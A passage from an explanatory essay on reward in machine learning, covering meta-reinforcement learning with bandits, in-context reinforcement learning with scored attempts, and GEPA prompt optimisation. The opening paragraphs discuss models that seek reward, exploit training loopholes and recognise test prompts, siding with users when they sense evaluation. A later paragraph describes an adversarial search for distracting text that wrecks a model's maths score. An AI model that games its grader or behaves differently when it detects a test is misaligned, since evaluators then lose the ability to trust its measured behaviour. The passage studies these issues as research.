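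The beliefs would have to come from training, as in the o3 experiment, because capable models detect when a prompt is testing them. When a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and sided with the user. A model optimizing for its score would have good reason to side with the user on such a test.

Even clear evidence that a language model seeks reward would not show why it does. Reinforcement learning updates may have strengthened the habit, or the model may be imitating the clever AI systems that seek reward in many stories in its training data. Turner suggests training a model on text that doesn't mention reinforcement learning or misbehaving AI, to see whether it still seeks reward.

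The number of loopholes may also matter. Golechha and colleagues gave their models only three, few enough for a model to memorise. They expect that with enough variety, a general habit of looking for whatever earns reward would become easier to learn than a long list of tricks. Researchers could check this by training some models on a few loopholes and others on many, then testing each model on a loophole it has never met while varying what it believes the grader rewards.

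## Agents that keep outcomes outside their weights

Most of the policies described so far never received their rewards as input; only the training software used them. If designers include the reward in the policy's input, training can produce a policy that keeps improving after its parameters stop changing. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, built such policies at about the same time.

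Both teams used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network carries some of its activations over from one step to the next, so an outcome can affect later choices without changing the weights.

### Five pulls on eleven arms

The usual test is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player faces several arms with unknown payouts and tries to earn as much as possible in a limited number of pulls. An episode here is the whole series of pulls on one set of arms.

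One of Wang and colleagues' versions has eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. Arm 11 never gives more than 1, but its reward is always the best arm's number divided by ten. Before each pull, the network receives its previous choice, the resulting reward and the pull number. The table shows what the trained network does in an episode where arm 7 is the best.

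| Pull | Information about the previous pull | Arm chosen | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | 0.7 |
| 2 | Arm 11 paid 0.7 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | Arm 7 paid 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Arm 7 paid 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | Arm 7 paid 5 | 7 | 5 |

The total is 20.7. A player who ignored arm 11 and tried the others one by one until they found the best one would earn 11 on average.

The weights did not change during these five pulls. The experimenters reset the activations between episodes. If arm 3 is the best arm in the next episode, the agent uses the same weights to choose arm 11, gets a payout of 0.3 and moves to arm 3.

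The slow learner in this experiment is the training algorithm, a policy-gradient method with a critic, which adjusted the weights over many episodes before the test. It credited the first pull with the payouts that followed, so choosing arm 11 became more likely even though that arm pays badly. It couldn't have stored the best arm in the weights, because the experimenters picked a new one at random for each episode. The fast learner is the trained network, which finds the best arm in a new episode in one pull. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes the same split between slow and fast learning in Duan and colleagues' method, where the weights change only after a fixed number of episodes and the activations adapt in between.

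In the eleven-armed game, the agent only has to remember its last choice and the payout to determine its next choice. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, each of two arms paid 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise paid nothing, so a single payout was weak evidence of an arm's probability. Each episode lasted 100 pulls and had new probabilities. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits.

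The network did better than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal for problems of this kind. These results are averages for the best five of 100 training settings, so a typical run probably did worse. When the researchers left the reward out of its input, the network did no better than chance.

To play the two-armed game well, the network only needs to track the number of wins and losses on each arm and the number of pulls left. The order of the wins and losses doesn't affect how good an arm is likely to be, so the network, like MENACE, doesn't need an episodic record.

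Duan and colleagues tested their networks on bandits with up to 50 arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 on average, the Gittins index 82.8 and the trained network 83.5. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it matched the index. The network could therefore play that well, but reinforcement learning had not found the right weights. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for a learned algorithm to come close to the best possible one: the network must be flexible enough, and training must find the best weights for it. The experiment with 50 arms seems to have met the first condition but not the second.

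### When a reward is a reason to switch

According to the law of effect, a payout strengthens or weakens the response that produced it. The fast learner instead uses the payout from arm 11 as evidence about where the best arm is. A payout of 0.7 leads the network to arm 7, which it has not yet pulled in that episode. The network leaves arm 11 after one pull whether the payout is 0.1 or 1.

Wang and colleagues adapted a task from neuroscience in which this difference is easier to see. Action 1 leads to state A three times in four and otherwise to state B, while action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward nine times in ten and the other once in ten, and which state is better varies between episodes. Suppose the agent takes action 2, lands in state A and gets a reward. By the law of effect, it should now be more likely to repeat action 2. But A is probably the better state, and action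 1 is more likely to lead there. With no other evidence, action 1 now has a 66 per cent chance of earning a reward and action 2 only 34 per cent.

The trained network tended to switch to action 1. Neuroscientists usually take this pattern as a sign that a learner plans with a model of the task, although the algorithm that trained this network uses no such model.

Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other possible interpretations, and Thorndike's law of effect could provide one. The network's input includes the last action, state and reward, so training could have linked each combination of them to a response. After action 2, state A and a reward, for example, the linked response would be action 1. The law would then describe how training produced the weights, with the earlier reward as part of the situation. It still wouldn't describe what happens during the test, when the reward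 makes the agent less likely to repeat the action it has just taken.

How a network uses a payout as evidence depends on its training. In some of Wang and colleagues' bandits, one arm paid with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so a loss on the first arm made the second more likely to be the better one. Networks trained on these linked arms did better on linked arms than networks trained on unrelated arms, but worse on unrelated arms, presumably because they still treated a loss on one arm as evidence about the other.

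The same team also adapted a 1949 experiment by Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always covered food. After practising with many pairs, the monkeys needed only one choice to learn which object of a new pair was correct. The network chose between two pictures it had not seen in training. From the second choice onwards it always picked the rewarded picture, even if its first choice had been wrong, whereas the amnesic patients EP and GP had needed weeks to learn eight pairs. However, only 43 per cent of training runs with the best settings reached the top level of performance.

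The idea of reward as evidence may apply to people and animals too. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposed that biological reward signals, such as those from high-calorie food, are evidence about a more basic kind of value that the mind tries to maximise. He compares them to the image on the retina, which is evidence about an object's distance but is not the distance itself. A rational agent of this kind would have no reason to stimulate its own reward signal, because it would only be misleading itself.

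The recurrent networks match only part of this description. They use the payout as evidence, but the training algorithm maximises the same number, so the experiments don't show that the networks aim at anything beyond the payout. Experimenters could separate the two roles by feeding a trained network a false payout. If arm 7 were the best and the network were fed 0.3 after its first pull, it would presumably go to arm 3 and earn 1 instead of 5.

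### Scores kept in the prompt

A language model can receive its earlier rewards as text. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested a simple procedure they call in-context reinforcement learning. After each attempt, their software adds the attempt and its score, labelled "Reward", to the prompt and prompts the model to try again. The prompt contains no explanation of what was wrong with an attempt. In the main version, the instructions alternate between trying something completely different and giving the best answer the model can in light of its earlier scores.

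One of the tasks Song and colleagues used was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In a sample prompt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt begins with 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, which each get the top score of 3. It then adds 6 and 4 to make 10, which scores 0. Anyone who reads this can keep the first two steps and multiply 6 by 4 instead. GRPO would treat the good steps and the bad one alike if it had only a score for the whole answer. The sample is only an illustration, because the worked examples in the prompts include a solution for the same four numbers.

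GPT-4.1 made 50 attempts at each of 100 problems, and the same model, with a different prompt, scored them. When the prompt included its earlier attempts and their scores, it solved 90 per cent of the problems at least once. It solved 49 per cent with independent attempts, even though the researchers used the true answers to pick out the successes. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes comments on its own attempts, reached 47 and 44 per cent.

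The advantage was smaller on other tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game of science experiments, the method's average best score was 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 75 for independent attempts. On AIME competition problems, Qwen3-32B scored 46.7 per cent with the method and 43.3 per cent with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem in 30. With the model's thinking mode on, Self-Refine was ahead by one problem.

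Song and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see what mattered. Results got worse when they set every reward to zero, when they kept only the last three attempts in the prompt, and when the prompt gave no rewards and just asked for something different each time. The model therefore benefited from the scores as well as from trying different answers.

In a test of whether it could learn something it didn't already know, GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 papers published after its training data ended, working from their titles. The reward was the share of the real abstract's text that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44 and Reflexion reached 0.46, while in-context reinforcement learning reached 0.59 after 200 rounds. This measure doesn't penalise extra words, so a model can raise its score by writing longer abstracts with a wider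 vocabulary. The improvement is therefore good evidence that the model used the scores, but weaker evidence that it discovered what the papers were about.

In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B five earlier attempts at a writing task, each labelled at random with a reward of 1 or 10. They examined 2,048 attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much each earlier piece of text affects the next one. In 29 per cent of them, attention to an attempt varied with its label, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. Some heads gave more weight to attempts with high rewards, and somewhat more heads favoured those with low rewards. Because the labels were random, the quality of the attempts can't explain this. The test doesn't show that these heads cause the next answer to improve.

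### Written lessons against weight updates

A record can also include the reason an attempt failed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that rewrites a model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. The software runs the current prompt on three training tasks and collects the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a list of the documents that a search missed. A language model reads these and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three tasks, the software adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger validation set. The next round starts from a prompt drawn at random from those that did best on at least one validation task, which keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success.

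One of these prompts was for a system that answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. It began as a single sentence and grew into a long list of instructions, including a warning against simply rephrasing the question for the second search. In the prompt's example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, so the suggested second search is for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. This detail probably comes from a particular training question, and it is far easier to spot than any trace in a network's weights. It still isn't a full episodic record, because it leaves out the attempt and its score.

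Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which adjusts weights, using Qwen3 8B on six tasks. GRPO had 24,000 training attempts for each task.

| Task | Score before | After GRPO | After GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
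| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, and about 6 points higher on average. It used between a third and a thirteenth as many attempts. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts counts only the 678 that GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench, out of 3,593 in total. But the totals understate GEPA's advantage in training, because most of its attempts were for validation, while all 24,000 of GRPO's were for training. GEPA needed between 79 and 737 training attempts to reach its best results.

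GRPO's lead on AIME is nine correct answers out of 150, with five attempts at each of the 30 problems. A few pages of advice may help less with hard maths than with a task where the main difficulty is knowing what to search for, but one small test isn't enough to establish this.

The two methods also learned from different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA received the names of the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that more detailed feedback can improve a search regardless of where the system stores what it learns. It also cites Chang and Chen, who found that GRPO did better than a simpler prompt-search method on some tasks. Running GEPA with only the scores would show how much of its advantage comes from the written feedback.

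Later results with GEPA are mixed. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt included instructions to give only the final answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, so some answers that had nearly matched the official ones now matched exactly. Some of the gain therefore came from learning the test's conventions, as may have happened with random rewards. The result comes from a single optimisation run, so another run might do better or worse.

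*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports using GEPA to search for a prompt that would make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions about as often as other people do. With a budget of about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA found no prompt that improved on the original. The metric gave 1 if the model's verdict matched a person's and 0 if it didn't. It may be hard to tell from one mismatch what general instruction would have prevented it.

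In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA wrote the prompt for an agent doing tasks in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and to 195 after the second. Much of the added text was lessons named after individual tasks, and some details appeared to apply only to those tasks. The lessons from the first set made the agent worse at later tasks.

GEPA has its own credit-assignment problem, which may help explain this. The score applies to the whole prompt, so a useless or false line can survive alongside a useful one, just as a muddled step can survive in a correct answer. A written lesson has the form of knowledge *that* something works, unlike a bead count or a weight. But the test shows only that the prompt as a whole works, not that each statement in it is true.

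*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combines the two methods, alternating between adjusting the weights with GRPO and revising a small population of prompts with GEPA. The group of answers to each problem includes some written under different prompts.

### Records that only the trainer uses

Song and colleagues call their store of attempts an "experience buffer". It becomes part of the model's input, whereas a replay buffer is used only by the training software. Replay buffers suit methods that estimate the value of each action, because a record of what happened after an action stays accurate even if the policy has since changed.

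A trained policy behaves exactly the same after its trainer deletes the replay buffer. But if someone deletes the attempts from Song and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4.1 goes back to playing the Game of 24 as it did on its first attempt. Similarly, resetting the activations returns the bandit player to its initial behaviour, and restoring the original prompt undoes GEPA's improvements to a system.

Some trainers save only the questions, not the model's attempts at them. *Prompt replay* (2026) speeds up GRPO by saving questions that gave a useful training signal and asking them again later. The model writes new answers each time.

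### What a record buys and what it costs

The main benefit of a record the agent can use is speed. The bandit player needs one payout to find the best arm, while a policy-gradient learner starting from scratch on the same arms would need many. But the agent first has to be trained to use the record. The bandit player gained this ability through long training on similar problems, and GPT-4.1 gained it through training on an enormous amount of text and through other training.

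A record is also easier to correct. An engineer can delete a mistaken line from a prompt, and the line then has no further effect on new tasks. Removing the effect of one policy-gradient update is much harder, because the update changed the policy that produced all the later episodes.

Written lessons can move between models. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B, and its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed for GPT-4.1 Mini raised the score to 65.2. A change to Qwen3 8B's weights would be of no use to GPT-4.1 Mini, which has different weights.

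The record takes up space in every prompt that includes it. For maths problems, Song and colleagues had to shorten past answers to fit at least 32 attempts into the prompt. In their writing task, Self-Refine's performance levelled off and then fell as its prompt grew. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA rewrote the prompt for a model that checks another model's use of software tools. The prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens, and the scores on two parts of the test rose by 1.5 and 2.8 points. The system has to process the extra tokens on every check, whereas a weight update doesn't lengthen the prompt.

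An agent can also misuse information in its context. A lesson from one task may look relevant to another where it doesn't apply, as probably happened with the terminal tasks. Even harmless text can interfere. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. A few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, mixed in with the formatting instructions, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76 to 10 per cent. Most of its responses ended with the words "final answer" instead of a number.
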